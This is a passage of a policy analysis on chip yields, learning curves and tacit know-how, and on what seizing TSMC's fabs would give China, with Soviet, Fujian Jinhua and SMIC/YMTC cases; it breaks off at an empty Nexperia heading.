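Suppose a company announces that 60% of its phone chips work, and each chip measures one square centimetre. Its defect density is then about 0.51 per square centimetre, so it should expect hardly any working dies the size of an H100. Without the die size, we could infer very little from the 60% figure.

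Yields also depend on the age of the process. In survey data from 2005 to 2008 that Goldberg and colleagues analysed, all the reported orders from China had yields above 75%, compared with 89% of those from Taiwan and 78% of those from the United States. Chinese foundries did better because they mostly made older kinds of chips, not because they were more skilled. Taiwan was producing the newest chips, whose problems engineers had not yet solved.

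The model is too simple in several ways. Real flaws tend to cluster, because one scratch or dirty machine can cause many of them. When several land on the same die, other dies escape, so more dies work than the formula predicts. A common correction is:

Y = (1 + A × D0 ÷ α)^(-α)

A smaller α means stronger clustering. With α at 2, a defect density of 0.5 gives the large die a yield of 11% instead of 2%, and a density of 0.1 gives 51% instead of 44%. Designers also allow for flaws. The H100's die contains 144 copies of its main processing block, but Nvidia sells the chip with at most 132 switched on, so a die with a few broken blocks may still be usable.

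Other losses make the formula too optimistic. Tiny random differences between transistors can make a circuit too slow or unreliable even if no particle or scratch has damaged it. *Rare event simulation for electronic circuit design* (Jonsson and Lelong, 2021) notes that such variation can be the sole cause of yield losses in nanoscale processes. In its example, a manufacturer makes a million memory circuits with a million cells each and can tolerate only 100 bad cells in total, so the probability that any one cell fails must be at most one in ten billion. Packaging causes further losses, and one bad connection can waste two good processor dies and all the memory beside them.

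### How costs fall with experience

Engineers usually improve the yield as they make more chips. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90% of a new chip's early output may be faulty, and that this share can later fall below 10%. Since the wafers cost about the same either way, raising the share of working chips from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each working chip to a ninth.

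Economists describe such improvements with a learning curve, in which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage, called the learning rate, each time cumulative output (everything produced so far) doubles. At a learning rate of 20%, cost falls to 80% of its starting level after one doubling, 64% after two and 11% after ten, which is close to the ninefold improvement above. The first doublings take little time and later ones take much longer, because after ten doublings cumulative output is 1,024 times its initial level.

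For years, the standard estimate of the chip industry's learning rate was 28%. Irwin and Klenow traced it to a 1974 magazine article and a government study that had only compared average prices with total output. To get a better estimate, they used quarterly shipments of seven generations of memory chips by 32 companies from 1974 to 1992. They had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices using a model of how the companies competed.

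Learning rates ranged from 10% to 27% across the chips and averaged 20%. A company learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a competitor making one more. Companies learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones, and Japanese companies learned no faster than others. Experience with one generation of chips usually helped little with the next. A later study of the same type of memory, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found less learning after accounting for companies making several products at once. It also found that learning was strongest early in a chip's life.

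Memory chips are much more alike than the products of a foundry, so these results may not apply to TSMC. In the February 2026 version of their study, Goldberg and colleagues estimated learning for foundries directly. They used 17,089 responses to a quarterly survey of fabless companies from 2004 to 2019, which covers about a fifth of the wafers that such companies bought worldwide. The companies reported how many wafers they bought, the price, the kind of chip and the foundry's country. The survey does not name the foundry, so the model treats each country as a single producer. Like Irwin and Klenow, Goldberg and colleagues had to infer costs from prices. Their model allows for a foundry deliberately charging less at first to gain experience sooner.

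The estimated learning rate depends heavily on whose output counts as experience:

| What counts as experience | Learning rate | 95% confidence interval | Cost left after ten doublings of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foundry's own output with the same technology | 4.5% | 3.6% to 5.4% | 63% |
| Also its output with other technologies | 12.4% | 6.3% to 18.1% | 27% |
| Also foreign foundries' output with the same technology | 22.3% | 16.4% to 27.9% | 8% |

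The estimate rises because of how latecomers set their prices. Chinese foundries began selling 90 nm wafers after Taiwanese and Japanese ones, at prices that started lower and fell only slowly. If only their own output is counted, they seem to have learned little, but their low first prices make more sense if they started with knowledge from the earlier producers. Goldberg and colleagues can't rule out early subsidies as another explanation, but latecomers in several other countries also entered at lower prices than the leaders.

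### What the 22% means

People could easily take the 22.3% to mean that a foundry's costs fall by that much whenever it doubles its own output. In fact, they fall by that much when its experience doubles, and the study defines experience as a weighted sum:

experience = 1 + own output with this technology + 0.18 × own output with other technologies + 0.14 × other countries' output with this technology

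A foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer it makes itself as from one made abroad. But foundries abroad have often made more than seven times as many wafers in total as a latecomer has, so the latecomer may have learned more from their production than from its own.

Suppose a latecomer with no other products has made 100,000 wafers with a certain technology, and foundries elsewhere have made 3 million. Its experience is 100,000 plus 0.14 × 3 million, or 520,000. If it doubles its own output while the others make nothing more, its experience rises by only 19%, to 620,000, and its costs fall by about 6%. If it had learned nothing from the others, its initial experience would be only 100,000, and its costs would be about 80% higher. This second calculation applies the model beyond its data, since the weights are averages for foundries that could trade freely, but it gives a rough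 idea of how much a latecomer might lose by being cut off.

How much it would really lose depends on how the knowledge crosses borders, which the study cannot determine. A customer may take what it learned at one foundry to another, ASML may use one fab's experience to improve the machines it sells to others, and engineers change jobs. Part of the learning effect in the model may therefore come from foundries buying better machines. Goldberg and colleagues stress that none of these exchanges is automatic and that companies can withhold their technology from certain countries.

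History supports their emphasis on foreign help. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Japan's government managed the purchase of foreign licences in the 1950s, Taiwan set up a pilot plant with the American company RCA in the 1970s, and South Korea's three big chip companies made 22 technology agreements with foreign firms between 1983 and 1985. But these Asian latecomers were American allies with little reason to do without such help, so their history can't show how long a large and determined country would take without it.

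Irwin and Klenow's 20% and the newer 22% are similar partly by coincidence. The older study measures the price of a memory chip, which reflects any gain in yield. The newer one measures the price of a wafer, and a foundry and its customer often share the risk of bad yields. One early TSMC contract, for example, guaranteed a yield of only 65% on the first 300 wafers. Some of the gain from better yields therefore goes to the customer without changing the wafer price, so the cost of a working chip probably falls faster than 22% per doubling. Irwin and Klenow also found that experience rarely carried over to the next generation, whereas the foundries in the newer study clearly benefited from their work with other technologies.

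### How much is already written down

Chipmakers write down much more than Collins's physicists did. A fab's computers store the recipe for every step and the history of every wafer. Control software uses measurements taken after a step to adjust the settings for the next batch, a task that used to require an engineer. Anyone with access to these files would have a long head start over someone with only the machines.

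Intel has gone particularly far in reproducing its processes, through a policy called "Copy Exactly!". It develops a process in one fab and then duplicates in the others everything that might affect the result, down to the length of pipes. No plant may change a step on its own. Intel can thus move a process without knowing which details matter. If the physicists had copied the TEA laser this way, they would have included the metal frame and their laser would have worked. But Intel also sent engineers from the new plants to work at the original one, often for a year or more, and they could later call their colleagues there about problems. TSMC likewise brought engineers for its Arizona plant to Taiwan for training.

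IBM's experience also suggests that know-how can move quickly within a company. Irwin and Klenow quote IBM engineers who regularly compared a memory chip's yield losses at plants in Germany and Vermont and shared improvements between them, which raised yields at both. They also cite a study of the Japanese industry, which found that such gains transferred only partly between plants because yields depend on local conditions. Irwin and Klenow had no data on individual plants, so they could not settle the question.

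In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former TSMC employees with stealing secrets of its 2 nm process. One had moved to Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. Prosecutors said that he asked former colleagues for confidential files and photographed the files to help Tokyo Electron improve its etching machines, so that TSMC would choose them for 2 nm production. Tokyo Electron already had etching engineers and machines to test, so a few missing details could have been very useful to it. The case shows that TSMC's documents are valuable, but not that a company without such engineers could use them to make 2 nm chips.

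TSMC also worries about what people know. In November 2025, it sued Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice-president who had joined Intel, because it feared he would pass on its secrets. Files and people are worth more together, so the most dangerous leak for TSMC would probably be a whole team leaving with its documents.

### Whether AI can capture the rest

AI tools might let companies store more of their engineers' knowledge. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Meta and two American universities, argue in *Academia x Industry* that this will not happen unless companies work at it. Their paper is about designing chips, not making them. Designers remember, for instance, why a circuit may break a certain timing rule, or how to avoid a power problem at a particular node. An AI agent can't use knowledge that nobody has recorded, and it may violate an unstated assumption without anyone noticing.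 When an experienced designer leaves a human team, colleagues have usually picked up some of this knowledge by working together. If AI agents have taken over that work, the knowledge may be lost completely.

Lee and colleagues therefore want companies to record their rules, assumptions and standards in a form that AI systems can read. They also note that chip designers have far less data for training AI than programmers do, because companies keep their designs secret and store them in incompatible formats. These are the views of experienced practitioners, and the paper does not test them experimentally.

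AI could also reduce the supply of people with tacit knowledge. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an economy in which novices learn by working next to experts. Automating the novices' tasks raises output at first, but it can slow later growth, even if the number of junior jobs stays the same, because fewer novices then work with the best experts. However, if the same tools let each expert supervise more people, knowledge spreads faster. The model is not about chipmaking, and it is unclear which effect would be larger in a fab.

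There is good reason to expect more from AI, since it can learn from examples as well as from written rules. Fabs collect sensor readings, images and test results for huge numbers of wafers. A system trained on these data might recognise the pattern left by a worn seal even if no engineer had described it. The company with the most wafers would have the most examples, so such systems could at first increase TSMC's lead. They would also make its know-how easier to take, because a trained model is a file, and someone who stole it or seized the computers it runs on would not need any engineers to cooperate.

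## Judging what the capture of TSMC's fabs would give the captor

An army that took TSMC's fabs intact would get the machines, the stocks in the warehouses, the recipes on the computers and perhaps most of the engineers. Whether this amounts to controlling chip production depends on what "control" means. The captor might want any of four powers:

- to run the fab, which means making its existing chips at a useful yield
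- to improve it, by introducing new designs and new process nodes
- to direct its output, by deciding who gets the chips
- to deny that output to others

A captor has to run the fab before it can decide who gets its chips. Improving the fab takes everything that running it takes, plus new machines, current design software and customers with new designs. Denying chips to others takes much less, because anyone who can cut off the electricity or blockade the ports can stop the supply. But denial is a poor bargaining tool for a captor that can't run the fab, because it can't offer to resume deliveries to a government that gives in.

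Capturing an oil field usually gives the captor most of these powers. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) gives the example of Japan's seizure of Indonesia's oil fields in the Second World War. The paper argues that if TSMC could make advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, it would be a similar prize, and China would have a stronger reason to invade.

### The argument that capture fails

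Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN (2022) that "nobody can control TSMC by force" because the fabs rely on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and software diagnosis. During the pandemic, TSMC's engineers wore augmented-reality glasses to work with colleagues in the Netherlands and California.

Chen Ming-tong, the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, made a similar case to legislators that October, as reported in Bloomberg's *No need to blow up TSMC in China war, Taiwan security chief says*. China might get hold of the "golden hen", he said, but it would get no golden eggs. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published the same view in *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* and again in *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*. Put together, the argument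 runs:

1. An advanced fab needs a continuing flow of materials, parts and expert help from companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.
2. After an invasion those companies would stop helping, either by choice or because their governments forbade it.
3. The captor could not replace them before the fab's stocks ran out and its machines wore down.
4. Therefore the captor could not keep the fab running for long, let alone improve it.

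Liu and Chen both had an interest in persuading Beijing that it would gain nothing by capturing the fabs. Chen was also answering legislators who had read about American contingency plans for TSMC. Still, fabs' known purchases from abroad support the first premise well. The third is strong for EUV machines and weaker for chemicals and older machines, some of which China makes itself.

The second premise is a prediction about politics. The United States has cut off the Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua's fab, but it has never cut off a fab that its own largest companies depended on. The Council on Foreign Relations writes only that Washington would "presumably" refuse to support captured fabs.

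Even if all three premises hold, they show only that a captured fab would run down at a speed that depends on its stocks, not that it would stop at once, as Liu's wording suggests. They also don't reduce the captor's power to deny chips to others.

### A captured fab over five years

Suppose China takes Taiwan after a short war. The fabs are hardly damaged, most of the engineers stay, and the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea stop all deliveries and support on the first day. Apart from the embargo, these assumptions favour the captor.

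A week after the takeover, the fabs would probably be idle. Power cuts are known to disrupt fabs badly, as happened at Samsung's Texas plant in 2021. That Taiwan's grid would fail is an inference, but a fairly safe one because the island keeps little fuel in stock. Writing in The National Interest (*In a Cross-Strait Scenario, Taiwan's Semiconductors are Irrelevant*), *Taipei Times* columnist Michael Turton predicts that China would attack the power stations itself. He also argues that EUV machines left idle for even a few days would collect dust and soon become useless. "Useless" may be too strong, since Samsung's plant recovered, but that plant had no EUV machines and its suppliers were free to help.

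Three months after the capture, the captor would have few new advanced chips even if it had restored power and water quickly. An advanced wafer spends about three months in the fab, so if production restarted on day 45, the first new wafers would be finished around day 135. If the fab had 60 days of photoresist left at the normal rate of use, it would run out on day 105, before any of those wafers were finished. A careful captor would start fewer wafers and save photoresist to complete them. The production time is documented, but the restart date and photoresist stock are invented for this example, and the real figures could be better or worse. Finished accelerators would be even scarcer, because the embargo would also cut off HBM.

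After a year, the captured fabs would probably be making mostly older chips. TSMC's nodes at 5 nm and below, which brought in 69% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, depend on EUV. The wear on EUV machines is documented, but any figure for how fast their output would fall without ASML is an estimate. DUV lines should last longer. China's SMIC already makes 7 nm chips without EUV, so Chinese engineers and suppliers could keep some of TSMC's older lines running.

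Any estimate of China's position in the fifth year is inference. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China will have a working EUV machine of its own no earlier than 2030. A capture in 2027 might therefore give China fabs that it could re-equip by 2032, but TSMC's plants would need dozens of these machines, and the 2030 date is only for the first. By then TSMC's former rivals would probably be two nodes further on. They would also have replaced some of the lost production, so China's power to deny chips to others would be shrinking while its ability to make them was starting to recover.

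### Ways the captor could do better

China does much better if the embargo fails or never starts. Collins and Erickson (2023), in *Silicon Hegemon*, imagine a takeover without an invasion. Chinese forces hold live-fire exercises around Taiwan for months, insurers and shipping companies stay away, and TSMC loses more than half its market value. State-backed Chinese buyers then offer to buy 51% of the company, and Beijing promises safe passage for ships once the sale is complete. The fabs keep running throughout, and the new owner also gets about three months' worth of unfinished wafers.

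Collins and Erickson consider this unlikely, but they doubt that the allies would cut off a TSMC that was still supplying them. They note that Washington avoided serious sanctions on Russian oil for over a year because it feared the effects at home, and that TSMC matters several times more to American companies and consumers. Beijing could also supply chips to countries that kept up deliveries to TSMC and withhold them from others.

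Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, expect that sanctions would be hard to sustain even after an open invasion. China had about $3.2 trillion in foreign reserves when they wrote, and it could retaliate by nationalising about $2.1 trillion of foreign direct investment.

The harm an embargo would do to chip buyers depends on whether the fabs are still working when governments decide whether to impose it. After a destructive invasion, buyers would already have lost their supply, so an embargo would do them little further harm. After a coerced sale, the embargo itself would cause the shortage. The second premise is therefore fairly convincing for an invasion but quite weak for a coerced sale.

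The captor would also need the staff. Most of them live in Taiwan with their families, and many might keep working for pay or out of fear. China already has some people with relevant experience. *Star Hostage* (Brazil and Brazil, 2026) reports that people have moved between TSMC's operations in mainland China and Chinese firms under sanctions. But Collins and Erickson point out that it is harder to make people do a job well than to stop them from doing something. In a fab, a manager can't easily tell whether an engineer who failed to find a fault really looked for it.

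The number of AI chips a captor could make would depend heavily on the defect density. If it used 18,000 wafers, a tenth of the monthly 3 nm production that analysts expected for late 2026, for dies the size of Nvidia's H100, a rough calculation gives about 520,000 working dies at 0.1 defects per square centimetre and fewer than 20,000 at 0.5. A few months of production could therefore be a large gain for Chinese AI companies, but only if defects stayed low and the companies could find the memory to go with the dies.

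McKinney, an American defence scholar, worries more about the long run. In a Nikkei article quoted in The National Interest, he argues that China could learn from TSMC's EUV machines to build its own industry. After some short-term disruption, it "could emerge as a semiconductor superpower that is essentially self-reliant". Captured machines would help because Chinese engineers could measure every part, compare their prototype with a working product and question the technicians who had looked after it. The physicists who copied the TEA laser succeeded after this kind of contact with a working example.

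But those physicists had visited the people who built the laser. The people who know how to polish an EUV mirror work for Zeiss in Germany. A captor could measure how smooth a finished mirror is but couldn't learn from it how to polish another one that well. "Short-term" therefore seems far too optimistic for EUV. McKinney's fear is more plausible for TSMC's own know-how. Its recipes, wafer histories and engineers are in Taiwan, and they could help SMIC get better yields from the machines it already has.

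China might not need the most advanced nodes to benefit. Yadav and Reason estimate that training an AI model on older chips costs at most 10 to 20 times as much as on the newest, which a government could decide to pay. That would be a heavy burden at today's level of AI spending, but the captured DUV lines would at least add to the supply of older chips.

Finally, China could gain if its rivals lost more than it did. The analyst Claus Assholm describes this possibility in Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China might want to destroy TSMC*. He puts Taiwan's share of world chipmaking capacity at 22%, South Korea's at 28% and China's at 12%, and says China's share would jump to about a third if a war removed the other two. By his figures, it would rise to 24% (12 out of the remaining 50), or to only 15% if Taiwan alone were removed. These shares also combine simple and advanced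 chips.

For AI chips, the comparison is more favourable to China, because American AI companies depend on TSMC's best products, while export controls already keep many of them from Chinese companies. China would still suffer badly. It receives over half of Taiwan's chip exports, according to Vision of Humanity, and its electronics factories would have to find replacements during a war.

### Whether chips deter an invasion

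The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from attack. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) credits the phrase to the journalist Craig Addison. The idea combines two claims that people often fail to distinguish. The first is that China would gain nothing by seizing the fabs, so they give it no reason to invade. The second is that an invasion would deprive China of the chips it now buys, which should discourage it from attacking. Hsu (2022) relies on both, arguing that China's dependence on Taiwanese chips has deterred it and that it can't take the factories by force.

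Pham and Scholten think that the protection comes from the whole supply network. They call it a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation of soldiers with locked shields. Their study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), compares international crises and finds that trade in complex supply chains tends to keep the peace. It uses the chip industry as a case study to illustrate the mechanism. No past crisis put a company like TSMC at stake, so the study only indirectly supports applying this finding to Taiwan.

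Pham and Scholten also argue that American policy is weakening this protection. Export controls push China to replace foreign suppliers, and China would lose less by going to war once it had replaced them. They acknowledge that their advice to limit the controls assumes the risk of war is spread over many years. Someone who expected a crisis in the next two or three years might prefer to keep China's technology behind for now.

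Other writers doubt that chips figure much in Beijing's decision. Turton and the Council on Foreign Relations both point out that China claimed Taiwan long before TSMC existed. The Council expects that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic damage. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told the Council that Germany had similarly bet on energy trade to restrain Russia, but Russia sacrificed the future of its gas industry anyway. Liu himself later took this view, saying in an interview quoted by the Taipei Times (2023) that semiconductors would neither lead China to invade nor stop it from invading.

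Some evidence suggests that people in Beijing want the fabs. A prominent economist with government ties said that occupying TSMC's factories would be a top priority in an invasion, according to GZERO Media's *Will a silicon shield help protect Taiwan*. But one economist's remark is weak evidence of what Xi Jinping thinks, and even if the factories were a priority during an invasion, they might not be the reason for it.

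The doubters seem to have the better case on motive. But a government with political reasons to attack can still weigh the damage it would suffer and when that damage would be smallest, so the loss of chips might delay an attack without being the main reason for restraint. Chips may also affect whether the United States decides to fight. The US National Security Council has estimated that losing TSMC could cost the world economy more than $1 trillion, and Taiwan's limits on moving its newest technology abroad help keep other countries dependent on the island. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns that this dependence could draw the United States into a war with a nuclear power, and argues that protecting fabs would not justify one.

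### Destroying the fabs, evacuating engineers or disabling machines

The best-known proposal for keeping the fabs out of Chinese hands is McKinney and Harris's *Broken Nest* (2021). They think China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened, so deterrence has to rest on what would happen afterwards. They want Taiwan and the United States to threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities, which would leave China's high-tech industry without its main supplier in the middle of a war. Sanctions, armed resistance in Taiwan and the prospect of Japan or South Korea acquiring nuclear weapons would add to the punishment. McKinney and Harris concede that none of these threats would be enough alone. They also want Washington to reassure Beijing that it doesn't support formal independence for Taiwan.

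Beijing would have good reason to doubt the threat to destroy the fabs. Once an invasion had begun, destroying them could no longer deter it, and the Taiwanese would be wrecking an industry they would need after the war. McKinney and Harris suggest a mechanism that would destroy the fabs automatically if China invaded. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then cause an economic disaster. Their precedent is Sweden, which threatened to destroy its iron mines if Germany invaded in the Second World War. Germany never invaded, but it had little need to, because it could buy Swedish ore for most of the war.

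The threat to destroy the fabs could also harm Taiwan even without a war. In 2023, China's foreign minister publicly accused the United States of having a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and the Council on Foreign Relations fears that such talk makes the Taiwanese less willing to resist. *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, in The National Interest, also objects that Taiwan's armed forces need advanced chips for their missiles, and favours a chip embargo on China instead. Another advantage of an embargo is that governments can lift it. If an embargo held, destroying the fabs would add little, so the best argument for destroying them is the fear that an embargo would fail.

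Evacuating engineers would do less damage than destroying the fabs. American officials considered it in their war-gaming, according to Bloomberg. Nobody could move all of TSMC's roughly 73,000 employees, so Yadav and Reason discuss moving only those whose skills are hardest to replace. Taiwan would have to hold out long enough for these engineers to leave, and they would have to agree to go. Production would suffer while they were away, and they might not return even if Taiwan won. Because much of a fab's know-how belongs to teams, losing a few hundred key people could badly hurt a captured plant, but those people would also be much less productive abroad. The plan is a weak deterrent because Beijing might expect to close the ports and airports before the engineers could leave.

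Disabling the EUV machines remotely would not require the Taiwanese to sacrifice anything beforehand or to have an escape route. Bloomberg's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment if mainland China invades Taiwan* (May 2024) relies on anonymous sources, two of whom said ASML had assured Dutch officials it could do this. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, so outsiders don't know how well it would work or how long the effect would last. Evertiq's *ASML* suggests a remote shutdown may be unnecessary, because the machines would stop anyway once their specialists left.

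If it works, remote disabling would deprive the captor of the months of EUV production it might otherwise get before the machines wore down. That matters because even a short period of good production could yield many AI chips. The threat is also more credible than a threat of demolition, because a company and a government outside Taiwan could carry it out and would lose much less by doing so. But disabling the machines would not stop China from denying chips to everyone else, and the threat would not deter a government prepared to lose the fabs.

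### How much of each power capture gives

What China would gain from TSMC's fabs depends mainly on how it takes them and what their suppliers then do. The table gives rough judgements for an invasion followed by a firm embargo and for a coerced sale after which suppliers keep supplying the fabs.

| Power | Invasion, with an embargo that holds | Coerced sale, with suppliers still delivering |
|---|---|---|
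| Run the fabs | Almost nothing for the first few months; then older nodes, perhaps for years, and EUV nodes at low and falling output for a year or two at most | Yes, as long as most of the staff stay and work well |
| Improve them | No, until China has its own EUV machines in quantity, probably well into the 2030s | Partly, if ASML sells new machines and customers bring new designs |
| Direct the output | Only the few chips that the fabs still make | Yes, for several years |
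| Deny it to others | Yes, at once, until other countries rebuild the capacity | Yes, and selectively, so that it works as a threat |

The first column assumes little damage to the fabs. With heavy damage or successful remote disabling, the captor would probably get no EUV production. The second column depends on foreign governments tolerating the sale, and they could change their minds at any time. Each year of normal deliveries would give China more time to stockpile parts and train its own people, but also give other countries more time to build fabs elsewhere.

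China could deny the fabs' chips to others with a blockade, without capturing the fabs. An invasion would also give it a limited supply of chips, along with TSMC's files and the people who understand them. Other countries couldn't use an embargo to take back the files or the people, and the value of both would depend on how far China had already got in building its own supply chain.

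## Checking the claim against fabs that were copied, cut off or seized

No army has captured a leading-edge fab, so nobody has directly tested the claim that TSMC's plants would fail if captured. The closest evidence comes from chipmakers that had to work without their suppliers' help, or whose owners lost control of them. The Soviet Union is the oldest case and the only one that lasted decades.

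### Soviet copies of American chips

In the early 1960s, Boris Malin, a Soviet semiconductor expert, returned from a year in Pennsylvania with a Texas Instruments SN-51, one of the first integrated circuits sold in the United States. Alexander Shokin, who ran Soviet microelectronics, told engineers to copy it "one-for-one" within three months, according to Chris Miller's *Chip War*, quoted in CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025). Soviet chipmakers were still copying American designs two decades later.

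The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compares the dates of American microprocessors and their Soviet copies. The copies came three to seven years after the originals, with a lag of five years for Intel's 8080A and six for the 8086. Few were exact, because Soviet engineers had to adapt the designs to what their plants could make. They often split a processor across several chips because a single-chip version was harder to make with their equipment.

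The Soviets also made very few microprocessors. Companies outside the Communist countries shipped over 60 million in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or between 60,000 and 600,000. Low output slowed learning. In line with the learning-curve studies, American manufacturers credited their good yields to high volume, which let them quickly find the steps that ruined the most chips.

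The Soviet Union could get chipmaking machines more easily than experience. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) counts more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment that the country acquired between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, some legally and some through traders who used false papers and dummy firms. In one year it obtained 99 diffusion furnaces and 30 machines for growing silicon crystals. Zelenograd, the Soviet counterpart to Silicon Valley, got its equipment from the West "literally from scratch", according to a separate CIA document.

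The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that these machines had helped cut the Western lead to four to six years, down from 10 to 12 in the mid-1970s. The office wanted tighter export controls, so it had a reason to stress Soviet gains. But the CIA's report, which was secret at the time, also put the gap in microprocessors at four to six years. Smuggled machines presumably came without service contracts, so a state can get real use from equipment whose makers refuse to help. Both agencies still expected the Soviet Union to depend on the West for new technology, and the CIA expected the gap to widen again.

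One Soviet plant resembled a captured factory more closely. In December 1976, a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, an older technology that stores data in a magnetic film on wires. The sale included enough documentation to build duplicate plants. The factory was rated to produce 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, less than 5% of its capacity for that period. The CIA blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. A plant with the right machines and instructions can therefore fail because an ordinary material is poor.

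The Soviet economy explains much of the rest. The CIA lists secrecy between institutes, managers who put production quotas before quality, and design offices that worked badly with factories. Miller told Big Think that the Soviet Union also lacked the West's international supply chains and the huge civilian market that paid for American research. China today has an enormous electronics market and chip companies that compete with each other, so the Soviet record is a poor guide to how far behind China would stay. But any copier, Soviet or Chinese, can start only when it has the original, and by then the leader is already working on the next product.

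### Fujian Jinhua, 2018

Fujian Jinhua was a Chinese company founded in February 2016 to make DRAM, the main working memory of computers and phones. The state paid for most of its plant, which was worth about $6 billion. Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* reported in November 2018 that it had about 1,000 staff and a pilot line producing 5,000 usable wafers a month. It was within months of a deadline to start full production of about 60,000 a month. UMC, the Taiwanese foundry, was developing the process technology for it under a licensing agreement.

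The American memory maker Micron accused both companies of stealing its trade secrets. On 30 October 2018, the US government put Jinhua on the Entity List, its register of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Officials would deny licence applications by default, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018).

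Applied Materials' staff left on the day of the announcement. KLA and Lam Research recalled their engineers too, and ASML pulled out within days, abandoning work on a second production line. Many Jinhua employees learned of the departures only after their colleagues had gone. UMC suspended its research for Jinhua on 31 October. The Chinese equipment maker Naura kept shipping, and chemical deliveries continued, but these could not replace the foreign engineers or UMC's research.

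By early 2019, more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers whom UMC had sent to Jinhua were back in Taiwan, and UMC had dissolved the development team. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reports that Jinhua was running out of imported materials because of the ban and expected to stop production by March, about five months after the ban began.

UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, but an American judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024. By the end of that year, trade reports listed Jinhua among the Chinese companies selling cheap DDR4, an older type of DRAM. The plant had evidently restarted at some point, probably on a much smaller scale than Jinhua first intended.

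Changxin Memory (CXMT), a Chinese competitor in Hefei, was also trying to enter the DRAM business in 2018 and recruited from the same small pool of engineers. According to analysts at Samsung Securities, most market watchers expected both companies to be forced out of the market. CXMT kept its foreign suppliers, began volume production in 2019 and became China's largest DRAM maker. But it also had its own development team, so the ban may not explain the whole difference.

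Jinhua is the best evidence that an embargo can stop a chip plant quickly, but it was much more fragile than TSMC would be. It had no mature process, and the people who understood the one it was developing worked for another company. They left at the same time as the machine makers, so it is unclear which loss mattered more. A captured TSMC would start with a working process and probably most of its own engineers. But Jinhua had an undamaged plant, a government willing to pay for almost anything, and equipment much simpler than an EUV machine.

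### SMIC and YMTC after October 2022

Losing American support did not stop SMIC or YMTC in 2023, so that loss alone is not enough to stop a Chinese fab. YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies) makes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. The American rules of October 2022 barred both companies' advanced lines from receiving American machines and help from American citizens, and hundreds of engineers left Chinese fabs.

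Miller expected delay rather than collapse at the time. He told Noah Smith, in *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, that losing access to tools and expertise would make it harder for China to catch up. But he also said that ASML's on-site staff were critical to running its advanced machines and that YMTC had made its "impressive strides" with imported equipment. A reader could reasonably have expected serious trouble at both companies.

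SMIC and YMTC kept running and improved after the export controls. In August 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. YMTC's memory chips went from 232 layers of cells in late 2022 to around 270 by early 2025. The 7 nm process and the 232-layer memory are weaker evidence than they seem, because SMIC had already made some 7 nm chips before the controls, and YMTC must have developed its 232-layer memory with American machines and support. SMIC's move to large-scale production of phone chips and YMTC's later progress are stronger evidence.

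Several things helped them, including time to prepare. The United States put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, almost two years before its engineers left, which gave the company good reason to stock up on machines and parts. Chinese chipmakers kept buying heavily afterwards, and in the first half of 2024 China accounted for about half of ASML's system sales. Many of those machines went to fabs making older chips, but they still gave China more DUV equipment and more people who knew how to use it.

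The withdrawal was also incomplete. Japan tightened its controls only in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September, and both countries' controls mainly covered new machines. ASML and Tokyo Electron still had staff working in Chinese plants in 2026. SMIC and YMTC therefore lost one group of suppliers, while others kept repairing some of the machines that were hardest to replace.

Both companies kept their own engineers, who had run these lines for years. SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong Song, had led process development at TSMC and later worked for Samsung, so SMIC did not depend on a partner for its know-how as Jinhua had. Chinese equipment makers such as Naura and AMEC could also supply some etching and deposition machines. These suppliers probably mattered least at first, because no Chinese company could replace ASML's best DUV machines.

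Trained staff and continuing Dutch and Japanese support seem the most important of these explanations, because stockpiled parts are of little use to people who can't diagnose a fault. Tom's Hardware's *Intel, Samsung, and SK hynix hit by another abrupt US policy change* says that SMIC, YMTC and CXMT continue to operate although they never obtained licences for American equipment, but SMIC's suppliers did receive many licences in 2020 and 2021, mostly for older production. The article also warns that fabs will eventually find it hard to keep going without American spare parts. Four years after the rules, SMIC and YMTC had not reached that point.

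Their survival is strong evidence against the view that a fab can't stay open without all of its usual suppliers. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen under an embargo in which Dutch and Japanese suppliers left as well.

### Nexperia, 2025 to 2026

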